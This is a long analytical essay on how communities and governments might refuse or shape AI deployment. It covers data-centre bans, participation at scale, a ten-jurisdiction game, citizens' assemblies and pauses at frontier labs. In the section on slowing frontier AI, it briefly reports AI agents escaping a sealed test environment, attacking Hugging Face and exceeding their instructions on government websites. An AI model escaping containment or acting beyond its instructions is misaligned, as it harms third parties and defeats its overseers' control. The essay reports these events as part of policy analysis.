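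It is harder to say whether people may choose to give up their influence. A majority might decide that AI governs better and vote to transfer authority to it permanently. The precondition argument gives some reason to block such a vote, because it would also bind people not yet born and leave them no way to undo it. A temporary transfer that voters could actually cancel would not raise this objection.

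### Preferences that AI helped to form

All these arguments rely on what people want, and AI may increasingly shape that. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to produce and select more and more of the songs, stories, news and conversation that people encounter. Until now, a harmful belief has needed people to hold it, so one that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could sustain such beliefs without people, and could test new versions much faster than societies learn to resist them.

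Preferences formed this way can still count, because all human preferences depend partly on culture. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western idea of freedom as a source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many societies. Disqualifying preferences because culture influenced them would therefore leave nobody able to vote on anything.

There is also a good argument that majority support isn't always enough to make a transfer of power legitimate. Suppose 70% of a country's voters want a company's AI to take over the national budget, after years in which the same company supplied most of their news and companionship. The company had a motive and the means to produce that majority. A critic can doubt that the result gives the company authority over the voters without thinking the voters are stupid.

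Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues in *Concrete Research Projects* that people must align civilisation with humans and also "reciprocally align humans to human civilization".

Schools already do some of this when they teach children to respect a fair election. But voters can change what schools teach, and pupils can grow up to reject it. Douglas lists the proper role of paternalism in a world with highly capable AI as an open question. Paternalism means overriding or bypassing people's judgement for their own good. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that it fails to respect people even when it benefits them, and that philanthropists should work *with* the people they help. Both points apply to anyone who hopes to correct a population's values.

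Government control of AI-made culture would be especially risky. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that can decide which cultural expression is acceptable could weaken its own accountability, because it would be shaping the voters who are supposed to judge it. More direct democracy, by contrast, leaves the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture.

A procedure can reduce both dangers without anyone ruling on whose preferences are genuine. The country in the example could require independent information before the vote and a second vote two years later, and forbid any transfer of power that voters could not reverse. Ordinary decisions would be binding immediately, regardless of how people came to want them. This procedure would not stop a company that could keep shaping opinion for the whole two years, so it depends on people still having other sources of news and companionship.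 But it would not give officials the power to discard votes they dislike.

### Who should act

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared DAIR's manifesto with one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears human extinction, and one by the investor Marc Andreessen. The three also differ on who should have the power to shape AI's future.

| Text | Who should shape AI's future | What the writers expect otherwise |
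|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Governments working together, with a global "off switch" | AI disempowers and destroys humanity |
| Andreessen | Entrepreneurs and technologists in free markets | Stagnation |
| DAIR | Affected communities, especially marginalised ones | AI entrenches existing inequality |

MIRI gives ordinary people little role beyond supporting international action. Andreessen treats market success as a sign of having served others, and regards regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants communities involved at every stage, from first formulating a problem to publishing the results, and wants participants paid for that work.

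Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three share a kind of determinism, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They worry that this narrows the choices governments consider, and recommend judging policies by their observed consequences and adjusting them as evidence arrives.

The charge of determinism seems too strong. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse unless someone repairs it believes in human agency, and her warning can be checked. MIRI and DAIR both give warnings of this kind. Monitoring consequences is also a poor answer to MIRI's fear of extinction, since nobody could adjust a policy afterward. But the comparison does show how closely each view of who should act follows from a diagnosis of the risk. People who expect one global catastrophe want a global authority, while those who see the harm in daily inequality want power for the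 people who suffer it.

The comparison leaves out the programme for protecting human influence. MIRI's text describes an AI that pursues its own goals against humanity. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on such an AI, and their proposals give ordinary citizens more of a role, so it would be a mistake to attribute MIRI's preference for central control to them.

### Disagreements of principle and of fact

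Some of these disputes are about facts, and better evidence could settle them. They include whether AI will end institutions' dependence on people, how quickly that might happen, and whether anyone could reverse it. They also include whether broad participation produces worse decisions, as Himmelreich claims it may, whether a town's refusal moves a project to poorer places, and whether AI-made culture can overpower people's judgement, as some fear. Someone who changed her mind about these facts might reasonably change her preferred remedy while keeping the same values.

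Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Two people could agree on whom a data centre would help and hurt, and still disagree about whether affected outsiders deserve a vote or only a hearing. They could know that a town's veto would cost the region $6 million a year and disagree about whether the town owed the region anything. If they knew that an unelected body would protect human influence well, one might accept its authority while the other objected because she could not remove its members. They might also disagree about how much the living owe to people not yet born.

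The case for acting before there is a mandate depends on both fact and principle. How likely and how permanent the loss would be are factual questions, but people who all put the chance at 10% could still disagree on principle about whether that is high enough for anyone to bind others without their agreement.

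## Whether refusal holds under competition and participation works at scale

A refusal can be legitimate and still achieve little if someone else builds the system anyway. The competition argument holds that refusal can even backfire, because people who refuse AI lose money, military strength or political influence to those who deploy it, and power ends up with whoever worries least about the harm. Doug Kelly, head of the advocacy coalition American Edge Project, makes a version of this argument against cities that halt data centres. In La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, he compares the current building boom to the construction of America's railroads and highways.

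Participation is hard to scale. Twenty patients can share control of a clinic's software, but a general-purpose AI model has too many users for them all to meet.

### A game with ten jurisdictions

Suppose ten jurisdictions each decide whether to deploy an AI system. Each one that deploys gains 3, perhaps in tax revenue, but causes a loss of 1 for every jurisdiction, including itself. The loss might be in workers' bargaining power. If all ten deploy, each gains 3 and loses 10, for a net of −7, compared with 0 if all ten refuse.

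All ten jurisdictions would be better off if they all refused than if they all deployed, yet each has a reason to deploy. If only one deploys, it gets 3 − 1 = 2, while the other nine get −1 each. If nine have already deployed, the tenth gets −7 by deploying and −9 by refusing. Deploying is always better by 2 for a jurisdiction, because it keeps the whole gain and bears only a tenth of the harm it causes.

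Even a lone refusal leaves the ten better off by 7 in total, because the refuser loses 2 but spares each of the other nine a loss of 1. However, the benefit goes to the refuser's rivals. If the game is repeated every year, the refuser also falls 3 further behind each deployer annually, and the deployers can use their lead for lobbying, weapons or better AI.

### When refusal can bind

The result changes if refusers control something that deployers need, such as electricity, chips or skilled staff. If they can raise a deployer's costs by more than 2, deploying is worse than refusing, whatever the other jurisdictions do. For example, an extra cost of 2.5 lowers the payoff from deploying alone to −0.5. But if the deployer finds another supplier and cuts the extra cost to 1.5, deploying is again better than refusing.

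The Hollywood writers had this kind of leverage while the studios could not replace them. Towns sometimes have it too. Legal 500 describes a municipal authority that stopped offering water and sewer service to data centres after the municipalities that created it unanimously asked it to. A developer could not avoid the ban by moving to another of those towns.

Refusal also works when the harm stays local. If all ten units of harm fell on the jurisdiction that deployed, deploying would leave it with a net −7, so it would do better to refuse even if the other nine went ahead. Noise from a data centre and facial recognition on a city's own streets are close to this case. A worldwide loss of human influence is the opposite, because a town that refuses to contribute to it suffers almost as much as one that contributes.

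A coalition can help with harms that spread. If four jurisdictions refuse together, each gives up a gain of 3 but avoids a loss of 4, so each ends up with −6 instead of −7, even if the other six deploy. If only three refuse, they end up no better or worse off than if they had deployed.

Each of the four would do even better, getting −4, if it deserted while the others kept refusing. The others can deter this by threatening to deploy too, which would leave the deserter with −7. Their threat is believable because the remaining three get −7 whether they deploy or not. A coalition of all ten does much more good but is easier to desert. If one leaves, the other nine get −1 if they keep refusing and −7 if they deploy, so they will probably keep refusing, and the deserter gets 2. A coalition that large needs a penalty of more than 2 for leaving, such as a tariff.

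All this assumes that the AI system delivers a gain of 3. Amsterdam gave up very little when it dropped Smart Check, which had hardly outperformed the old process. The competition argument doesn't apply to refusing a system that doesn't work, and vendors have a reason to exaggerate what a buyer would lose by refusing.

### Jedlička's critique of gradual scenarios

The philosopher Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Both scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down.

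Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect from a technology as well as to what it does. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they may all withdraw their money and make it fail. Expectations about advanced AI could have the reverse effect by provoking enough opposition to redirect or stop its development before it arrives. He calls such a turning point the "social singularity".

His precedents include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, whose rioters attacked threshing machines. He suggests that workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise, because many are highly skilled professionals. He can imagine the losers forming a movement against AI if governments do not compensate or protect them, and a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI opposing that movement. He also expects the United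 States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ, so a uniform and permanent loss of influence worldwide seems unlikely to him.

A defender of the competition argument could accept nearly all of this. If countries adopt AI at different speeds, the faster ones gain a lead. In the game, a jurisdiction whose citizens force it to refuse loses 2 while the others carry on. Jedlička also concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that AI arms races are under way, and that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to make suppression easier.

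But this reply treats the gains from deployment as fixed, and protest can change them. A government that expects to lose an election over data centres gains less than 3 by approving them. If protest lowers its gain by more than 2, refusing becomes the better choice, as it does when a needed input is scarce.

American politics in 2026 offers some support for this. The newsletter article *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) reports that the governor of Texas went from calling his state the epicentre of AI development to pausing approvals within about a year. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes protections. The market intelligence firm Cleanview estimates that about 40% of pending American data centre capacity is planned for states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction. These are still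 only promises, and pausing data centre construction does not stop anyone in the state from using AI.

Jedlička's critique is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence without a fight. It is much weaker evidence about who would win, because he offers his historical cases as illustrations and does not estimate how often such resistance succeeds.

### Where refused projects go

Boulder City, Nevada, provides the clearest example of a project that moved after a refusal. According to Kump, the city's planning commission voted 6–1 in May 2026 against advancing a data centre on city land. In June, the federal Bureau of Land Management approved a data centre on 88.5 acres of public land nearby. The developer withdrew its application to the city in July. The bureau is considering at least 35 more applications related to data centres, covering over 24,000 acres in six western states.

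After the November elections, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, warned that investment would go "to other communities that have not shut themselves off".

Kump argues that projects are moving to places that cannot refuse or are too poor to want to. One of his examples is Richland Parish, Louisiana, where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty and Meta has committed more than $50 billion to a data centre campus. Louisiana changed its zoning rules and passed a tax exemption to attract the campus. The example shows that a poor area accepted a huge project, but not that a richer one had refused it. Many Richland Parish residents see the campus as a rare opportunity. In an Associated Press survey of voters, support for a local data centre was highest in Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi.

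Some refusals hold at the original site. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* reports that Amazon abandoned four planned data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, which already has the world's largest concentration of them. Most of the 122-acre site will go to housing and other uses, and Amazon will give the county 25 acres and $5 million for its housing fund. Amazon and the county disagreed about what the company had a legal right to build, but Amazon preferred a settlement to costly litigation. The neighbours will be spared the noise even if Amazon builds the same capacity somewhere else.

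One confirmed move cannot show how common displacement is. To measure that, a researcher would have to follow many refused projects, find out whether the same companies built the missing capacity elsewhere, and estimate how much of it they would have built there anyway.

Displacement would also weaken Kelly's argument about national interests. If a project refused by one American town goes to another, the country loses little ground to its rivals. Refusal reduces the country's capacity only if the project doesn't simply move. Opponents of local bans therefore can't claim that refusing the same project is both futile and crippling to the nation.

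### Laws that override or strengthen a local no

A higher level of government can take the decision about a data centre away from a town. West Virginia did this in 2025 with a law that passed the state senate 32–1. It exempts certified high-impact data centres from county and municipal rules on construction and operation, including zoning and noise. According to the state's summary, local regulation of these sites "has been preempted". The law also lets the data centres run their own small power grids, so a town would struggle to stop them by controlling the electricity supply.

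Arizona towns can refuse data centres, but they may have to compensate landowners. Proposition 207, which voters approved in 2006, requires governments to do so when land-use rules reduce the value of a property. According to *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown*, after Phoenix passed data centre rules in 2025, landowners originally requested $750 million in compensation, equal to a tenth of the city's operating budget. Phoenix gave four claimants waivers that let them build.

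Courts have rarely tested Proposition 207, but it can influence decisions before anyone sues. When Pima County passed a temporary moratorium, a supervisor who favoured tighter rules voted against it after hearing from the county's lawyer. In the game, Proposition 207 raises the cost of refusing, while control over an input raises the cost of deploying.

Massachusetts has moved in the opposite direction. Banker & Tradesman's *Will Mass. Take a Pass on Data Centers?* reports that Governor Maura Healey issued an executive order requiring developers to get local approval for a benefits agreement before they apply to state agencies. She had already halted a programme of tax breaks for data centres.

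Massachusetts had less data centre investment to lose than most states, because its commercial electricity prices are the third highest in the country. It has 168 megawatts of data centre capacity, while Greater Atlanta alone had 2,882 megawatts under construction in the first half of 2026. A local veto is politically easier to grant where few companies want to build, but it also does less there to slow the industry as a whole.

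Kump worries that minimum terms for data centres vary so much from place to place. Statewide standards could stop towns from undercutting one another, but defenders of local control point out that West Virginia used a state law to silence its towns. A state could avoid that danger by setting minimum standards for noise, water and electricity costs and letting towns set stricter ones. Developers could still go to another state, so even a good state law would only somewhat widen the coalition of refusers.

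### Participation versus scale

People usually take part in decisions about one system in one place, but a company may sell the same system worldwide. In *Participation versus scale*, Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) identify three tensions between participation and scale. Commercial development is centralised, while community projects distribute the work. Companies deal with publics they can calculate, such as all users of a certain age, while communities define themselves. Companies tend to value public input as a means to an end, while people in the participatory tradition value it for its own sake.

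Young and colleagues do not think these tensions are permanent. Companies had to invest heavily to make AI work in many settings, and they argue that participation needs comparable investment in its own infrastructure.

Participatory AI currently receives very little money. Davies and Tennison (2025) report in *The Participatory Turn* that volunteers organised a symposium on the subject before the Paris AI summit with less than $5,000, and more than 800 people registered. Just 0.001% of the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 would pay for nearly 1,500 such symposiums. But funding more meetings would not by itself give anyone a say over a company's model.

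In *Against Scale*, Hanna and Park (2020) question whether participation should aim for scale. They define scalability as a system's ability to grow without changing substantially. A barbershop doesn't scale, because each additional customer needs a barber's time. In what they call "scale thinking", people treat scalability as morally good, measure everything they can, and reduce a complicated activity to a few elements they can count and adjust.

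This way of thinking favours users who resemble one another, since a company can serve them all with one product. People who differ from the expected user have to adapt or go without. Hanna and Park cite the owner of a hair salon with mainly Black customers. She found that her business barely appeared on the review site Yelp. Customers could have helped by "checking in" on the site, but many already felt that too many people were watching them.

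Their alternative is mutual aid, in which people meet one another's needs and try to change how resources are distributed. Bed-Stuy Strong, a network in Brooklyn, delivered food and money to neighbours during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its volunteer developers chose to build software that supported relationships within the neighbourhood rather than software that served as many people as possible. Someone might donate one week and need help the next, so the software could not treat donors and recipients as separate groups. It also had to help volunteers notice differences in need, such as those between an elderly person living alone and a family with children.

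Hanna and Park suggest asking whether a system centralises or distributes power, whether it treats people's contributions as interchangeable, and whether it encourages people to organise. These are useful tests for a participatory process. A company that polls a million users for one-word answers would do badly on all three.

The case against scale is weaker as an answer to structural risk, because that risk can spread across a market or the world whether or not anyone wants the remedy to spread. Rejected applicants in the invented city could lend one another money and share news of vacancies, but that would not change the software that forty employers use. One of Hanna and Park's own examples suggests that a government can extend a local idea to many more people. They say that the Black Panther Party's free breakfasts for children provided a model for a national school breakfast programme.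 However, the people reached by a government programme may not get the control that the original organisers had.

### Three layers for participation

Suresh and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for combining local control with large AI models. They argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much control communities can have over *foundation models*, general models that other developers adapt for particular tasks.

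Participation in these models hits a ceiling partly because a few companies own most of them and have little incentive to share power. But a government or an open-source project would hit it too, because a model meant for every purpose has no particular community to answer to, so participants have to discuss very general principles. A teacher may have useful things to say about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should care more about respect or about clear intentions.

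Suresh and colleagues therefore divide participation among three layers, which they name after the parts of a floor.

The *foundation* is the base model. Its developer should involve people over a longer period and in more decisions, including the choice of training data. The developer should also respond to demands from the groups working on the other layers.

The *subfloor* serves one field, such as healthcare or journalism. Charities, unions, local governments or advocacy groups would own shared resources for that field, including datasets, adapted models, audits and complaints procedures. Because these groups deal with one field, they can tell who should be involved and which harms to look for.

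The *surface* is a particular use, such as a chatbot in one clinic. Patients and staff there would help decide whether and how to use the model.

One of the proposal's three hypothetical cases involves software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. At the subfloor, patient groups from different communities would pool recordings of their dialects and accents. They would use the recordings to adapt a shared speech model and test it for dangers they had identified, such as errors in the care of Black mothers. Each hospital would then decide with its patients whether to adopt the software, and individual patients could opt out.

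If 500 hospitals each had to test the software on ten dialects, they would run 5,000 tests. A shared organisation could run ten and publish the results, which would leave the hospitals more time for local questions.

It also has a drawback that Suresh and colleagues do not discuss. If all 500 hospitals use the same adapted model, a mistake that the shared tests miss will appear in all of them, much as one vendor's error affected applicants wherever they applied in the invented city. Hospitals could reduce this risk by sharing the tests and the data but choosing among several models.

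In the journalism case, a union such as the NewsGuild would gather its members' work into a dataset that AI companies must pay to use. The union could also demand that companies remove members' work from existing datasets. One writer has almost no leverage over an AI company, but publishers and writers together may control an input that it needs. Of the cases, this one would give participants the most power, provided courts uphold their copyright claims and the company cannot manage without their work.

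The third case concerns software that banks and payment companies use to detect fraud. People could report wrongly declined payments through a hotline, and groups at high risk could make test purchases. Working groups would look for patterns in the results and issue guidance through an existing industry council. But the firms would decide how to apply that guidance, so by Arnstein's definitions this looks more like consultation than shared power.

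Suresh and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. It is already unclear who should be held responsible when a chatbot encourages someone to harm himself, and extra layers could make responsibility even less clear. Powerful companies could take over a subfloor organisation or use it for show. An organisation with a very broad remit, such as representing everyone who speaks English, would recreate the centralisation it was meant to avoid. Participation also takes time from people who may have little to spare.

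Competition also affects the surface layer. A hospital that turns down a transcription tool may lose money or staff to one that accepts it. A subfloor organisation could help if it persuaded most hospitals in a region to refuse together or insist on the same conditions. But none of the layers gives the public the power to stop a company from training the base model.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

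A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. In 2023, the British campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI alongside the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its 11 randomly selected members proposed actions for industry, universities and government, none of which had to follow the advice. Before the Paris summit of 2025, thousands of people contributed to an online consultation on its agenda. Davies and Tennison, who both work at Connected by Data, say that such activities remained "firmly on the margin".

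Companies have run larger exercises. *Participatory AI?* (Young, 2025) describes forums that Meta and a Stanford laboratory held with thousands of people from around the world. One question was whether people should have romantic relationships with chatbots. The forums produced polling results, which Meta could use or ignore. OpenAI funded experiments in public input, but Suresh and colleagues found that many gave no explicit guidance on how to use the findings.

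Anthropic's poll had a more direct effect because the answers shaped a model's training, but the company still decided which answers to use. It kept principles that most participants agreed on and dropped the more divisive ones, such as those about whether a model should put individual or collective good first.

Young warns that random selection may give too little say to the people with most at stake. If a system harms one person in 50, a random panel of 11 has about an 80% chance of including none of them. A forum of 1,000 would include about 20, whom the other 980 could easily outvote. Organisers could reserve seats for people the system harms, or let them question the panel before it decides. Either would make the panel less representative of the whole public to hear more from those people.

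A government could give an assembly more power by promising in advance to adopt its recommendations or hold a parliamentary vote on them by a fixed date. But a national assembly's decision to refuse an AI system would still bind only one country, and in the ten-jurisdiction game, refusing alone lowers that country's payoff by 2. The assembly could instead recommend a conditional refusal. If four countries each promised to refuse as long as the other three did, none would have to act alone, and all four would be better off than if everyone deployed.

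## Whether the remedies can be combined

People could combine the two kinds of remedy by level, with towns and workplaces handling local harms while national and international bodies protect humanity's overall influence. They could also combine them in sequence, with refusals giving legislatures time to reform institutions. Both plans could fail if each remedy weakens something the other needs.

### Dividing the work by level

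Local governments can deal with harms that stay local. Projects such as data centres are harder because they can cause local and global harms at once.

One answer is a *floor*, such as state minimum standards for data centres that towns may exceed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one for American AI law in November 2026. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants federal rules for the leading developers that leave states free to demand more.

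Suppose national law requires 30 days of outside testing before a company releases a powerful model, a state requires 60, and a town refuses to host the company's data centre. The company can obey all three by testing for 60 days and not building in that town. This works only because all three rules limit what the company may do. A national minimum that states and towns can add to does not help a government that needs some town to host a project.

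A division by level also needs an upper level that works, and in 2026 no international body could set the pace of AI development.

### Attempts to slow frontier AI

Attempts to slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, show how much time refusal can gain and who controls that time.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The ban would stay until, among other conditions, the public strongly supported lifting it. Over 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In principle the statement combined refusal with participation, since nobody would be allowed to build the technology until the public agreed. But it was not binding, and it did not specify how public support would be determined or in which countries.

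In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the same problem the ten jurisdictions faced. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* reports that one signatory, Laura Weidinger of Google, also objected to a race without assurances that the technology served the public interest.

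The government could already delay individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another because of officials' concerns.

OpenAI then stopped some of its own work. In July its agents had escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September it paused training of its newest models again, after agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. It said more pauses would probably be necessary, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. That month it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did poorly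 in safety tests. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the developers' case for slowing AI development. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. By September 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He added that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would give people time to deliberate.

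His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. None of the steps gave the public a decision to make. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes this as letting others watch, not slowing down. The second would need an exemption from American antitrust law so that competitors could discuss it.

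Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that monitoring by the evaluators would work either. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn much less than Anthropic's staff to end up applying for jobs at the company.

The early evidence on this is mixed. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and it could publish what it found, but it had no power to slow the company's work.

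On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay is small compared with the acceleration METR had measured. A company that works twice as fast as last year but stops completely for six weeks still does in a year what would have taken 92 weeks at last year's speed. Anthropic did not stop completely, since its smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

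Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that outsiders can't check the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since the company mentioned a delay of over a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic decides when the delay ends.

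Company executives made nearly all these decisions. Employees influenced the decisions through the letter, and officials had some power over releases. The reports of the pauses mention no public vote or consultation. By early December the outside evaluation was unfinished and OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra, but both companies had released newer frontier models in November.

The companies' leaders also proposed stronger limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. One measure of capability he proposed was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that companies use different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without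 changing its original score. Pachocki therefore wanted to combine several measures.

Amodei's second essay proposed a law under which regulators could block dangerous training, releases and internal use. He accepted that voluntary measures were not enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger the public. These were still only proposals in December. The pauses had provided weeks of extra time, but the institutions that were supposed to use it did not yet exist.

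### A simulation of institutional reforms

Sequencing also depends on how long people have before they lose the ability to reform anything. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, from March 2026, estimates this with a simulation. Sahoo models an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions, C, which changes each year as follows:

next year's C = C × (1 − δD − α)

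D is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and δ (delta) is how quickly this delegation erodes people's capacity, C. The term α (alpha) is the loss from lack of practice, which applies only in years when people don't use that capacity. As C falls, the institution delegates more, which makes C fall faster. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding C takes more resources than any institution would choose to commit.

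With δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, an institution that delegates everything and never practises loses 17% of its capacity a year. Sahoo reports these times until the loss becomes irreversible:

| Reform | Years |
|---|---|
| None | 18 ± 3 |
| Formal ways to contest decisions, or guaranteed attention to high-impact problems | 25 ± 4 |
| Protected budgets for long-term work | 38 ± 5 |
| Protected budgets and three other structural reforms together | Beyond normal policy horizons, with capacity recovering |

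The other three reforms reserve some decisions for human deliberation, create separate forums where regions and generations can discuss their values, and limit how far power in one area can spread to another, for example by restricting companies' political speech.

The timing depends on the assumed parameters. With slower erosion (δ = 0.03, α = 0.02), C reaches the threshold after 40 to 50 years, and with faster erosion (both 0.15), after 8 to 12. Because the equation allows C only to fall or stay level, any steady loss must eventually take it below any threshold above zero. Sahoo nonetheless takes comfort from the fact that C reaches the threshold in every case.

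For the same reason, the published equation can't produce the recovery in the last row. The paper also doesn't explain how each reform enters the equations, so the ranking may simply reflect how strong Sahoo assumed each reform to be.

The evidence for the parameters is also poor. One work cited for how fast unused skills fade is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Sahoo checks the model against American federal spending on prevention, which reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper says the $150 billion was about 86% of all federal spending, but total federal spending that year was well over $2 trillion. Even correct figures would not show what happens when institutions delegate to AI.

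The simulation therefore gives no reason to think that people have 18 years, or that protected budgets would give them another 20. Its underlying idea, that a right to contest decisions requires staff, money and practice, is more useful. Oakland's nine volunteers found this when they tried to get documents from the police. Sahoo also warns that a complaints procedure can make people more willing to let an institution delegate, even if hardly any complaints succeed. Weak participation would then speed up the loss of human influence.

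### Four conflicts

A local veto can conflict with a global agreement to slow AI when the agreement requires something to be built. Otherwise, a town that refuses a data centre only slows AI further. Suppose countries agree to train large models only at guarded sites that foreign inspectors can visit, but no town wants to host one. The government could invite 20 towns to apply and offer to pay whichever accepts. If each town independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance of all 20 refusing would be about 1%.

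Real towns would influence one another, and the town that accepted might be the one that most needed the money. Still, this design would remove most of the conflict without forcing any town to host a site. A town could not host a project the agreement banned, even if it wanted to, but it would keep its right to refuse.

AI delegates and direct participation compete for the same decisions. An agency might settle 300 questions a year about its AI systems, while most residents have time for four meetings, on one question each. Delegates could settle the other 296, but whoever chose the four would control the agenda. To prevent this, the agency could let any 200 residents take a question away from the delegates by signing a petition, and then hold a meeting where only people could speak and vote.

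That would also give residents regular practice in deciding things together. It would not remove the conflict, because residents can petition only about questions they notice, and many would depend on their delegates to tell them about those questions.

An aggregate can rise even when one group loses a veto. Suppose each of a town's 100 residents is sure to attain any one of eight goals. New AI services raise this to 16 goals for 90 residents. The other ten lose their veto over cameras outside their homes, which leaves them with four goals each. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1, which gives extra weight to the weakest, the town's total still rises by about 0.6 bits.

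Separate figures for each group would reveal the loss, and a law could forbid the town from removing a group's veto without its consent. But the law would also protect a rich district that used its veto to keep out housing for poorer people. Even with better figures, people would still have to argue about which vetoes deserve protection.

Refusal can also deprive people of tools for coordinating. Residents who reject all AI can't use an AI delegate to negotiate with a company, and inspectors checking a worldwide slowdown might want AI to search more records than people could read. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

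People can avoid much of this conflict by refusing only particular uses of AI. A city could bar its police from using facial recognition and still offer tenants an AI delegate. That would not satisfy someone who objects to the data centres, or to companies training models on writers' work without permission, because the delegate might depend on both. Inspectors could rely on electricity records, chip sales and site visits instead, but these would probably show less.

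A developer that refuses to release a model creates a similar problem. According to Exame, people at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies. The public would be safer from misuse, but the companies would have better tools than anyone who had to bargain with them. A law could reduce this advantage by also limiting internal use, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit the use of a model for research on more capable ones.

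### A combined design for a public agency

An agency is a practical place to combine the remedies because it already has a budget, legal duties and a known group of users. Suppose an agency decides 40,000 benefit applications a year and wants an AI system to recommend which ones to approve.

The agency could not test or buy the system without the approval of a 15-member panel. Benefit recipients would elect ten members, and the agency would choose five by lot so that people outside organised groups had a chance to serve. The panel could refuse for any reason, including one that fits no category on the agency's forms. A refusal would last two years, after which the agency could apply again. Members could hire their own experts. They would also see the error rates of human caseworkers, so that they knew what a refusal would leave in place.

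If the panel approved the system, an official would still have to make every decision to deny benefits, with at least 40 minutes for each and access to the original documents. Auditors would mix in some bad recommendations to see whether officials caught them. Caseworkers would decide one application in ten without AI, so that the agency could switch the system off if necessary.

Every year, the agency would publish how many applicants had challenged decisions, how many had succeeded and how long the challenges took, both overall and for each group. It would also report what the panel had refused or tried to change, and how the agency had responded. These figures would show who could get a decision changed, though they would not capture all the influence people have.

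If the AI recommended denying 5,000 applications, reviewing them would take about 3,300 hours. Deciding 4,000 applications without AI would take another 8,000 hours if each took two hours. The agency would need about seven workers whom full automation might have replaced, which would cost $560,000 at $80,000 each. With another $210,000 for the panel and its experts, the arrangement would cost about $19 per application. A government short of money would be tempted to cut this budget, which is a good reason to protect it by law.

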